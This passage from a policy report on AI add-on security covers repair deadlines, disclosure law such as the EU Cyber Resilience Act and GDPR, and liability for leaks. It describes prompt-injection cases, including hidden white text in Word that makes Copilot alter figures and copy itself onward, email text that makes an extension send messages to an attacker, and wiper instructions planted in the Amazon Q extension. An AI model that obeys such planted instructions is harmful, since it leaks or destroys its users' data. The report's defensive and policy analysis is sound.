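| Opera Neon | Not tested | No CVE; $900 |

The companies found it easier to accept the extension attack because it broke a rule they already enforced against extensions controlling the browser. Google and Microsoft could each change some code, name the repaired version and assign a CVE. No such rule defines how far an agent may go in acting on the email it reads. The University of Washington researchers found no clear way to solve the problem without reducing what the browsers can do. Firefox's AI Mode, the least risky product in their study, was also the most limited.

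The bounties for Claude in Chrome and Opera Neon may have been small because the extension gained fewer powers there than in Chrome or Comet, not because their makers took the flaw less seriously. However, Microsoft paid $5,000 for an attack with similar effects in Edge.

### When one company owns both parts

Google repaired the Gemini panel without waiting for anyone else, because it makes both the browser and the assistant. Microsoft also makes both Word and Copilot, but the attack on Copilot in Word that Håkon Måløy reported in March 2026 still worked 144 days later.

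Måløy's hidden text can make Copilot halve the figures in a report. It is worded as a rule for tracking sources to get Copilot to copy it into the finished file. A colleague who later uses that file with Copilot can spread the text further, which is why the press called it a "Word worm". Constantin explains that Word removes the text's colour and size before passing the document to the model. Copilot therefore receives words that are invisible on the page in the same form as visible ones.

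Like the flaw that allowed the Claude for Excel leak, this one is a gap between two parts, but here Microsoft owns both. Microsoft could have Word drop or flag text that a reader cannot see. That would defeat the white lettering, but an attacker could put the same instructions visibly on page 90 of a long annex. Microsoft could also use ordinary code to compare the figures in the finished report with those in the source and show the user any differences. That check would work however the attacker worded or hid the instructions, but it would not stop them from spreading.

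Microsoft repaired the Edge flaw in the same summer, so it was not slow to repair every flaw. The kind of flaw seems to have mattered more than who owned the parts. Google and Microsoft could keep an extension out of a browser panel, but Copilot has to read documents to work on them. These few cases are not enough to show how much having one owner for both parts helps. It removes the delay of finding and persuading another company, as with Arkose, but it does not help when the owner has not found a repair that works.

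### Deadlines for repairs

A marketplace can put pressure on developers to repair flaws by setting deadlines. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, gives developers of add-ons in its marketplace less time to repair more severe flaws.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Chrome Web Store allowed 10 days to repair a critical flaw (a score of 9 or more) and 28 days to repair a high-severity one (7 to 8.9). If Google had treated ClaudeBleed as critical, Anthropic would have had until 7 May. It released its update on 6 May, so it would have met the deadline, even though LayerX bypassed the repair almost at once. A deadline therefore needs a test of what counts as a repair. Anthropic would have missed the deadline under the simplest test, which is that the person who found the flaw can no longer make the attack work.

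The severity of the simulated click flaw depends on a setting. The deadline would have been 18 June with a score of 7.7, or 31 May with the riskier setting's score of 9.6. Anthropic missed both, since the flaw was still there on 14 July, 54 days after the report. A store should probably use the higher score whenever the developer offers the riskier setting to ordinary users, because an attacker will look for the people who have chosen it.

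Google took about ten weeks to repair a high-severity flaw in the Gemini panel, so it too would have missed its own four-week deadline. A browser maker may need longer than an add-on developer because it has to check that a change does not break websites and extensions for billions of people. But a store owner that sets strict limits for others should publish the limits it accepts for its own assistant.

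A single deadline for repairing prompt injection flaws would encourage companies to ship something quickly and call it finished. It would make more sense to set one deadline for containing the harm, such as by disabling the function the attack uses, and a later one for a lasting repair. The store should also not count the time an update spends waiting in its review queue.

### What "fixed" can mean

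A flaw such as ShadowPrompt can be fixed in the ordinary sense. The extension used to accept a message from Arkose's page and now rejects it, which anyone can check. A company that says it has fixed prompt injection may be making the much weaker claim that an attack succeeds less often than before.

Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome show how far such a rate can fall. When Anthropic launched the pilot in August 2025, it reported that its defences had cut the rate of successful attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, was not reassured, and had predicted two days earlier that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Anthropic later reported a rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8. It says in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that none of the attacks in its original evaluation succeeded against three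 newer models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without the extra filters it normally runs. In September 2026, Borah was still using the 11.2% figure, which badly understates the progress.

The tests differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a rough calculation shows how much the reduction matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attacker needs only six attempts for a better than even chance at 11.2%, but nearly 870 at 0.08%. The additional attempts give a vendor far more opportunity to notice and block them, although someone who can send thousands of emails cheaply may still get through.

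The calculation also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work, but real attackers do not choose their techniques at random. Anthropic measured the 0.08% against a collection of techniques already known to be effective. The average over such a collection can be very low even if one new technique works nearly every time. Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outdo automated systems at finding creative attacks. Even if 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

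A company can make a stronger claim about what a misled model can do. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT in Google Sheets no longer writes scripts. Anthropic could say that Claude in Chrome cannot send a message until the user has approved that exact message in a window that no web page can reach. Either statement stays true even if an attacker changes the wording of an attack or the vendor changes the model.

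In a useful repair notice, the company would therefore state whether it has closed the attack route or lowered the attack's success rate. If it has closed the route, it would name the repaired version and state whether whoever found the flaw has retried the attack on it, as Koi did within three days of Anthropic's January update. If it has lowered the success rate, it would report the number of attempts, the model and settings, and whether the testers could invent new attacks. Customers could then decide whether to turn the add-on back on for everyone or only for staff who do not handle confidential data.

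## Telling users, customers and authorities

On 17 July 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a version of its Amazon Q coding assistant in which an intruder had hidden instructions to delete users' files. AWS replaced that version about 31 hours later but told customers nothing for almost five more days, by which time a journalist had published the story. The instructions did not work, but customers with the compromised version installed had no way of knowing they should check their computers.

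### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q runs as an extension in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. AWS wrote the extension, and Microsoft was the host platform and ran the marketplace. The marketplace page showed more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

AWS keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes. Its build service, CodeBuild, held a token for that repository with broader permissions than it should have had, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder obtained the token through an automated build and used it to add code, which AWS then included in version 1.84.0. The intruder told 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's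 AI Coding Agent*, that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater".

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to date the events in UTC. The intruder added the code on 13 July, and AWS released it on the evening of 17 July. AWS removed the code late on 18 July and released a clean version, 1.85.0, early the next morning. 404 Media published its story on the afternoon of 23 July, and AWS issued its first bulletin 11 hours later.

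AWS quietly replaced the bad version, then quietly withdrew it from Microsoft's marketplace. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, complained that there was no changelog note, advisory or CVE. In its bulletin, AWS describes the withdrawal as its own action and does not say whether it told Microsoft why.

The first bulletin was also misleading. AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, AWS added a CVE and revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension, that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and that customers should remove every copy of 1.84.0.

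Quinn doubted that AWS could know that no customer had lost anything, because the assistant was instructed to record its deletions on the user's computer, where AWS could not look. Every copy contained the same syntax error, which partly answers this objection. But Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a later report from a cloud security firm, states that the code ran on users' machines before it failed. The attack failed in both accounts, but a customer deciding whether to inspect a computer would still want to know that an intruder's code had started running on it.

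The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* quotes a former AWS manager who said AWS's silence was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code. The article points out that an earlier advisory would have let customers scan their computers right away.

The many other companies that build software with CodeBuild needed a different warning, because an intruder could have stolen their tokens in the same way. AWS (2025) told them in a second bulletin, published on 25 July, to stop automatically building changes proposed by strangers, check their logs and replace exposed credentials. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, Michael Bargury of Zenity asked AWS to also publish the searches it had used to find the intruder, so that others could run them.

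### What each audience needs

AWS's customers, CodeBuild's users and outside investigators each needed different information, so one bulletin could not serve them all. The table lists proposals for what a company should tell each audience and when.

| Audience | What it needs to know | When |
| - | - | - |
| Other companies that control a part | How the attack works, which of their parts or tokens it involves and whom to contact | As soon as it appears that they could stop the attack or that it affects them, in private |
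| Customers | Affected versions and dates, which of their data may have leaked, what to do now and what nobody knows yet | As soon as they can do something useful, even if there is no repair |
| Authorities | A short warning, then the cause, the damage and the repair | Within the legal deadline, with updates |
| The public, including other defenders | The product and versions, a CVE, the cause and the signs of an attack | After a repair, or at once if attackers are already at work and users need to act |

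A developer has contact details for organisations that pay it, but often not for people who installed a free extension from a store. The host platform can reach them through the product itself. Microsoft, for example, could have shown a message in Visual Studio Code to everyone with version 1.84.0. A developer that doesn't inform the host therefore loses the best way to reach some of its users.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

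The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is the law that comes closest to requiring such notice for add-ons. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer has to report any vulnerability in its product that a malicious actor is exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, it sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet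 from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform that passes it to the national response team and ENISA. The platform was running by 14 September, as Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Reports go to authorities privately, so outsiders have little evidence yet of whether add-on makers are filing them.

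The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves, but it sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team may inform them instead.

It is fairly clear that AWS would now have to report the Amazon Q incident, despite the syntax error, because severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget. If AWS understood what it was removing on the night of 18 July, its early warning would have been due by the night of 19 July and its fuller notification by the night of 21 July. Both deadlines would have passed before AWS published anything.

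Companies would not have to report many of the flaws that researchers find in AI add-ons, because the Act requires a report only once a company knows that someone has used the flaw in a real attack. When PromptArmor made Claude for Excel leak figures, it was attacking its own workbook, so no malicious actor was involved. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that an attacker can exploit, so a company would find it hard to argue that a model's susceptibility to hidden text falls outside the definition. But gaps in add-on logs make it hard for the company to discover that a real attack has happened.

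### Which add-ons the Act covers

The manufacturer is the company that markets a product under its own name, even if a contractor wrote the code and the product is free. For an AI add-on this is normally the add-on developer. Whether the add-on counts as a product is less clear. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. Software that users only access on a remote server usually falls outside it.

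According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance includes browser extensions in the Act but excludes websites that don't support a product's functions. Claude in Chrome is therefore covered. ChatGPT for Google Sheets probably isn't, because both Sheets and the add-on's scripts run on Google's servers. Claude for Excel falls between the two because it has an installed package, but that package loads the program from Anthropic's server, as a browser loads a web page.

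This distinction makes little sense to a customer. Two assistants could leak the same figures in the same way, but only one developer would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. Other laws may fill part of the gap. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important organisations, covers digital service providers, and that another law, DORA, covers technology services in finance.

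The AI model raises a similar difficulty, because whether it counts as part of the product can depend on who writes the add-on. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or had it designed under its own responsibility. Anthropic's model servers seem to meet this test for Claude in Chrome. A model that a small developer rents from OpenAI for an extension probably fails it, because OpenAI designed the model for general use.

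Marketplaces are also hard to classify. A company that supplies another firm's product without changing it is a distributor, and from December 2027 a distributor that learns of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. A store that only lists a developer's product may instead count as an intermediary, with fewer duties. Either way, the store's owner is still the manufacturer of its own software, as Google is of Chrome. A company that substantially changes someone else's product can also become a manufacturer.

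### Telling the maker of a faulty component

The Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains that component. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the manufacturer should use the maker's reporting channel if there is one. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the vulnerability if it can confirm that the maker already knows, or if nobody maintains the component any more. If attackers are exploiting the flaw elsewhere but not in the manufacturer's product, the manufacturer can choose whether to tell the authorities.

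AI add-ons need this sort of rule, but it may miss the two most important relationships. Excel is not a component of Claude for Excel, so the rule would not require Anthropic to tell Microsoft that Excel's image formula had contributed to a leak. A rented model may not be a component either, since it never becomes part of the software that the developer supplies. The rule clearly covers a code library inside an extension's package, which is useful, but it leaves reporting voluntary in the harder cases.

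The reporting duties also start before the duty to tell a component's maker about a flaw, which begins in December 2027. Until then, a developer can meet the 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities without telling the maker, the only company that could repair the flaw.

Manufacturers had little time to work this out because the Commission published its guidance less than seven weeks before reporting began (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). The EU's Official Journal published it only on 17 November (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026).

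### When personal data leaks

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to a leak from a hosted or installed add-on only if the leak involves personal data. It would cover a stolen mailbox, but not the revenue projections that left the test workbook in the Claude for Excel case.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When staff use an AI add-on for work, their employer is normally the controller and the company that runs the add-on is often a processor. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them.

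Only the controller has a fixed deadline for reporting a breach, 72 hours after becoming aware of it. European regulators generally treat the controller as aware once the processor has told it, so a slow processor postpones the deadline, and a longer chain of companies postpones it further. With Claude in Microsoft's Copilot, for example, news of a breach at Anthropic would usually go to Microsoft first and then to the customer. If each company took two days to pass it on, the customer's deadline would fall seven days after Anthropic learned of the breach.

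The chain of notifications can also fail to start. After a leak like CellShock, Anthropic could argue that it had no breach to report, because the data left from the customer's copy of Excel and Anthropic's own systems weren't breached. The customer would still have a breach to report if the workbook held personal data, but might not find out about it.

### American laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. A leak from an add-on would rarely count as such an incident. California's definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe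 more likely. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

A hijacked assistant does not clearly count as a model out of control, because a leak of spreadsheets or email injures nobody, and an assistant fooled by a stranger's hidden text has not deceived its developer. Both laws also apply only to the company that develops the model, so a small firm that builds an add-on using a rented model would have no duty under either.

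Ordinary state laws on data breaches are more relevant. California's law requires a business that holds personal data for someone else to tell the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has had 30 days to tell the people affected. Like similar laws elsewhere, it covers only certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a social security number.

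### What marketplace terms could add

A host platform can require notice by contract where the law does not. Google's terms for software that connects to its services require developers to report unauthorised access to their users promptly, but only as far as the law already requires. Under the voluntary British code for app stores, a developer that learns of a personal data breach should tell the store operator and other affected developers, but the code sets no specific deadline.

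Neither text would have made much difference in the Amazon Q case, because there was no known leak of personal data. A more useful clause would cover any malicious code or hijacking, whether or not data had leaked, and would set a deadline in hours for a first message. It would also bind the host, which is sometimes the first to notice misuse. Salesforce noticed first in the Gainsight and Klue cases, and both times it alerted the developer within about a day. With a contract, developers could rely on that speed.

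Developers may hesitate to accept a strict reporting clause when the host sells a competing assistant. Anthropic, for instance, might not want to tell Microsoft early about every weakness in Claude for Excel. The clause could allow only the host's security staff to see the report and to use it only for security purposes.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a model vendor publishes a browser extension that summarises webmail, and a European insurer uses it under a contract that makes the vendor its processor. Hidden text in an email makes the extension send customers' messages to an attacker. Suppose also that the extension store's terms require the vendor to tell the host within 24 hours of confirming an attack, but require nothing of the host.

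| Hour | What happens | Which deadline it starts or meets |
| - | - | - |
| 0 | The host notices the extension contacting an unfamiliar server and begins an inquiry | None |
| 30 | The host tells the vendor | None, while the vendor investigates |
| 36 | The vendor confirms that an attacker has taken messages, and turns off the function | The Cyber Resilience Act's deadlines start, as does the 24-hour deadline in the store's terms; the vendor also has to tell the insurer without undue delay |
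| 60 | The vendor sends the authorities an early warning and confirms the attack to the host | Meets both 24-hour deadlines |
| 84 | The vendor tells the insurer | The insurer's 72 hours under the GDPR start |
| 108 | The vendor sends the authorities a fuller notification | Meets the Act's 72-hour deadline |
| 120 | The vendor releases a repaired version | The 14 days for a final report start, ending at hour 456 |
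| 156 | The insurer notifies the data protection authority | Meets the GDPR deadline |

All parties have met every deadline with a fixed time limit, yet the data protection authority learns of the theft six and a half days after the host first saw signs of it. A regulator might well decide that the vendor's 48-hour wait before telling the insurer was an undue delay, but that decision would come after the harm was done.

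The outcome changes a good deal if the host and the vendor talk sooner. If the host calls the vendor at hour 1 and the vendor again needs six hours to confirm the attack, the vendor can turn off the function at hour 7. If it tells the insurer six hours later, the insurer's deadline for notifying the regulator falls at hour 85 instead of hour 156. The earlier notice helps, but the insurer's clients benefit more from stopping the theft of their mail 29 hours sooner.

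Similar delays have occurred in real cases. Cloudflare did not hear about the Drift theft until three days after Salesforce and Salesloft had revoked the tokens. In the later theft, Context.ai and Vercel each held part of the evidence, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could not have helped until they compared what they had.

A company can also start counting its reporting deadline too late because it overlooked a message. The PromptArmor report that OpenAI overlooked described a test, so it would not have triggered reporting under the Act even if the Act had covered ChatGPT for Google Sheets. But a company could overlook a report of a real attack in the same way. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint, a distributor's message or a press article can start the reporting period, and that companies need to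 decide in advance who judges whether they have become aware. Regulators should be reluctant to excuse a company for not having read a message, since that would reward companies for not looking.

### When early notice could help attackers

Companies often delay public notice so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before users have a fix. The case for delay is strongest when nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. AWS handled another flaw in Amazon Q this way in 2026. Researchers reported it to AWS on 20 April, and AWS released a fix on 12 May, according to SC Media. Its bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), followed on 23 June, 42 days after the fix. Most users received the fix automatically, so attackers who read the bulletin had fewer targets by then.

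The same reasoning did not apply in July 2025. The intruder had written the attack, and a warning to remove version 1.84.0 would not have helped other attackers exploit version 1.85.0. AWS did have a reason to be careful about CodeBuild, because other customers were still exposed to the method the intruder had used. It could have kept that method private for a few more days and still told users of the extension which version to remove.

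Staying silent about a security problem also hides less than companies may expect. Zenity Labs reconstructed the Amazon Q timeline from a public archive of GitHub activity, even though some original entries were gone. Once a fix is released, a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what changed, so ordinary customers are the people most likely to remain unaware.

Prompt injection makes disclosure decisions harder because an attacker may need only a well-placed paragraph to exploit a flaw. A notice that names the vulnerable function could lead to copycat attacks within hours, and the vendor may not have a complete fix. But customers can usually turn off a function or block the add-on's access to confidential files without knowing what the hidden text said. The first notice can therefore name the product, the affected function and the precaution, and leave the attack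 method for later. Vercel did something similar when it identified Context.ai's app without explaining how to repeat the theft.

Telling authorities is less risky because a company can do it in private. Reports can still leak, so under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that first receives a report may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries. A vendor that fears a leak therefore has grounds to ask for that delay, but it must still meet its own 24-hour deadline.

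The other risk of early notice is that it will be wrong. Salesloft wrongly reassured some of Drift's customers, and AWS told Amazon Q's users that the issue had not affected them. Both companies spoke before they had finished investigating, and in each case the mistake was in the reassurance, not the warning. In guidance quoted by TechTarget, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their reports "progressively" as they learn more. Companies could update customers in the same way, starting with a message that lists what they have confirmed, what they are still checking and when they will write again.

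## Contracts, liability and who should bear the cost

After the companies have repaired the flaw that caused a leak and warned their users, the customer may still have to hire investigators, replace credentials, compensate its own clients and absorb lost business. Under the standard contracts for AI add-ons, it can recover little of these losses from anyone else.

### What the vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers get Claude "as is", with no warranty that it is free of errors. Anthropic excludes compensation for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, and caps compensation for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays Anthropic $30,000 a year and loses $2 million from a leak could recover at most 1.5% of its loss, and nothing if an arbitrator classed the whole loss as indirect.

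Anthropic promises to protect customers' prompts and Claude's answers with "no less than reasonable care". That promise would help a customer if an intruder broke into Anthropic's own systems, though the liability cap would still apply. It is less clear whether it would help after a leak like CellShock, where the figures left from the customer's copy of Excel.

The contract also includes indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customer supplied, and the cap does not limit this promise. If a client's figures leaked from a bank's workbook and the client sued Anthropic, the bank might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, except to the extent that Anthropic had broken the law or the contract.

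OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 had the same 12-month cap, but OpenAI accepted liability for indirect losses if it broke its own security commitments. These losses normally still counted towards the cap. OpenAI took no responsibility for "security failures" in other companies' services, which could include Google Sheets as the host of an add-on. It replaced that agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that monitors companies' terms. The newer terms still generally exclude indirect losses, and ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts similar exclusions on 292 of the 352 platforms the site tracks.

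OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, go further for agents, making users responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". A customer could argue that an agent following a thief's hidden instructions is not acting on the customer's behalf, but the clause does not settle the point.

### What the marketplaces promise

Microsoft's contract with developers gives the company wide powers and almost no liability. The 2024 version makes the developer "solely responsible and liable" for what it lists (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft certifies each product before listing it and may test it again later, but certification does not mean Microsoft accepts responsibility for it. Microsoft may also disable a product it finds is harming customers.

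Microsoft (2023) clarified that developers must tell its support team about a security incident that could affect customers. In September 2025, it added duties for products that include AI (Microsoft, 2025). These cover uses that the law prohibits and documents that it requires, but not prompt injection.

Customers can recover little from Microsoft if an outside developer's add-on fails. Under Microsoft's *Marketplace Terms* (2026), the customer buys directly from the developer and can recover only "direct damages up to $5,000" from Microsoft. That limit applies to lost data and disputes with the developer. Microsoft's general customer agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for its use of any Non-Microsoft Product". Claude in Copilot is different because Microsoft sells it as part of its own product and treats Anthropic as a subprocessor for most models.

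OpenAI protects itself similarly when it hosts other companies' apps in ChatGPT. Its *App Developer Terms* (2025) impose no duty on OpenAI to monitor apps and cap its total liability to a developer at $100. The developer must report breaches promptly and indemnify OpenAI against any third-party claim "arising from or relating to" the app. That wording is broad enough that a developer might have to pay even if its app worked properly and hidden text caused ChatGPT to misuse it.

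Each of these companies has written terms that pass the loss to someone else, and the customer bears most of it. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard ones or do without the product.

### What EU law changes

Contracts cannot remove people's right to compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that enter the EU market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. People will sue under those national laws, so protection could come late in a country that misses the deadline. An add-on already on sale could come under the new rules if a later update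 changes it substantially.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software whether it runs on the user's computer or on a remote server. Its preamble confirms this and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Google Sheets should therefore both count as products, though the Cyber Resilience Act may treat them differently.

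But the directive covers few of the losses that AI add-ons typically cause. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. Data leaks, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. If an attack like the one on Amazon Q succeeded in 2027, a hobbyist could claim for deleted family photographs, but a programmer could not claim for deleted work files. The analyst's employer could not claim for its leaked revenue figures. People whose personal data leaked might still have a claim under the GDPR, which the directive leaves unchanged.

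Where the directive does apply, it deals with divided control better than the contracts do. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component it integrated or agreed to, including an online service the product needs in order to work. The component's maker is liable too. If a small developer builds an extension on a model it rents from OpenAI, and a defect in the model destroys someone's private files, that person could probably claim the full amount from either company. The two companies would then divide the cost between themselves.

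A host platform could be liable if it presented an add-on as part of its own product, or if its own product was defective. In deciding whether Excel was defective, for example, a court would consider the foreseeable effects of other software that people use with it. A platform is not liable for an add-on just because its product accepts add-ons or it recommends certain brands.

A marketplace that just connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplied the product, and then failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. Microsoft could probably name one easily for Claude for Excel, since Anthropic contracts with European customers through an Irish company.

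Several of the defences that companies have used in these cases would be weak under the directive:

- A warning to open only trusted files does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though the injured person's own fault can.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but prompt injection is well known. The defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it.

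Poor records could also count against a company. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product lacked logging that safety law required.

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act addresses suppliers more directly, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system must agree in writing with the suppliers of its AI components on what information, technical access and help they will give. A developer that used a rented model to rank CVs in a spreadsheet would need such an agreement, but the developer of a general spreadsheet assistant normally would not. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must then cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out that change. Article 25 does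 not decide who pays for a leak.

### Host, vendor or customer

The law leaves most leaks to contracts, which raises the question of who should pay for them. The case for charging the host is that it profits from the marketplace and can remove an add-on for everyone. Microsoft takes a fee on paid sales in its marketplace, and it is easier to find and sue than a small developer with no money. But removal limits a leak only after someone notices it, and Microsoft earns no sales fee from free add-ons.

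Only the model vendor can retrain the model, and one improvement protects every add-on that uses it. After Anthropic declined to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber pointed out in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, yet released the extensions without one. This is a strong criticism, but it concerns the software around the model, so it supports holding Anthropic liable as that software's developer more than as a model vendor.

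A company that only supplies the model does not know how much harm a leak from each add-on could cause. If it had to pay for every leak, it would either charge users of a news summariser to cover the risk from a tool used by bankers, or ban the bankers' tool.

Customers know how valuable their data is, and they choose the add-ons and settings. If someone else paid for every leak, customers would have less reason to limit access. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that agents exist to chain actions together, so the remedy is for companies to control how they deploy agents. Anthropic had defended the extensions on similar grounds.

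But customers can choose only among the settings available to them. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, compared a customer's controls to the ropes around a wrestling ring, which do not manage what happens inside it. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC said that Anthropic "does not get a pass", but that organisations should expect startups to make such mistakes and protect themselves. That is sensible advice for customers, but it would be a poor rule for liability because it would reward companies for inexperience.

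### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose leaks through formulas cost one spreadsheet assistant's customers a total of $4 million a year. The figures in the table are invented.

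| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
| - | - | - | - |
| The developer blocks formulas that contact outside addresses | $0.2 million | $3.6 million | $3.4 million |
| The host holds back outside requests from formulas that add-ons write | $0.6 million | $3.8 million | $3.2 million |
| The model vendor trains the model further against hidden instructions | $2 million | $3.2 million | $1.2 million |
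| Customers inspect all the data they import | $3 million | $2 million | A loss of $1 million |

On these figures, the developer should bear the loss. But if ten assistants had the same weakness, their developers would spend $2 million in total, while the host's single change might still cost $0.6 million, which would make the host the cheapest cost avoider. The answer would differ again for stolen tokens or an employee who clicks "Allow All", so none of the three positions can be right for every failure.

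Nobody has reliable figures like these. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested an easier test, based on who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. For a flaw in how an add-on works with its host, that is usually the developer, which chose the model, the host functions and the permissions. In theory, the parties could reach the same result by bargaining, whatever the law said, but customers rarely bargain over standard terms.

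Making the host liable could also lead it to exclude useful products. If a host earns $2 a year from each user of an outside assistant but expects to pay $5 per user in compensation, it would do better to remove the assistant, even if each user valued it at $40. A neutral host might instead charge the developer another $5 per user. But Microsoft, which has its own assistant to sell, could use liability as an excuse to refuse a rival or overcharge it.

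This is a good reason to limit the host's liability, but not to abolish it. Host liability is most useful when the developer cannot pay or cannot be found, as with the AiFrame extensions, because the threat of a lawsuit does not deter such a developer. It adds less when the developer is as large as Anthropic or OpenAI. A host could fairly be held liable for faults in its own functions, for failing to act on a credible warning, and for listing a developer whose identity it had not checked. It could then avoid liability by meeting these duties, without having to exclude developers.

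### A proposed division of tasks

The table below is a proposed division of security tasks for an AI add-on in an office suite. No law or contract divides the work this way. Each task belongs to one party, so that nobody can assume someone else is doing it. A company that is both model vendor and developer has both sets of tasks.

A party that failed to do its task would pay for the resulting loss, up to a cap based on the likely harm instead of a year's fees. If everyone did their tasks and an attack still succeeded, the developer would pay, because it chose to combine the parts. A small developer would need insurance, and a lower premium for narrower access would give it a reason to request less access. Except for the legal deadline in the last row, the time limits are judgements based on delays in real cases. Any shorter legal deadline would still apply.

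| Task | Who must do it | Who must help | Time limit |
| - | - | - | - |
| List the add-on's parts and what each assumes about the others | Developer | Host, by documenting when its warnings stay silent | Before listing, and before any change to those parts |
| Test the model against hidden instructions and publish the results | Model vendor | Developer, by supplying realistic tasks | Before the add-on starts using a new model |
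| Check that ordinary code shows and limits what the add-on writes | Host | Developer, by giving access to the live add-on | Before listing, then every three months |
| Decide which staff, files and connectors the add-on may use | Customer | Developer, by making narrow access the default | Before staff use it, then every year |
| Supply logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals on every business plan | Developer | Customer, by storing and checking them | From the first day of use |
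| Take charge of a flaw report and send it to every company that could stop the attack | Whichever company receives it | The other companies, by confirming receipt | Three days |
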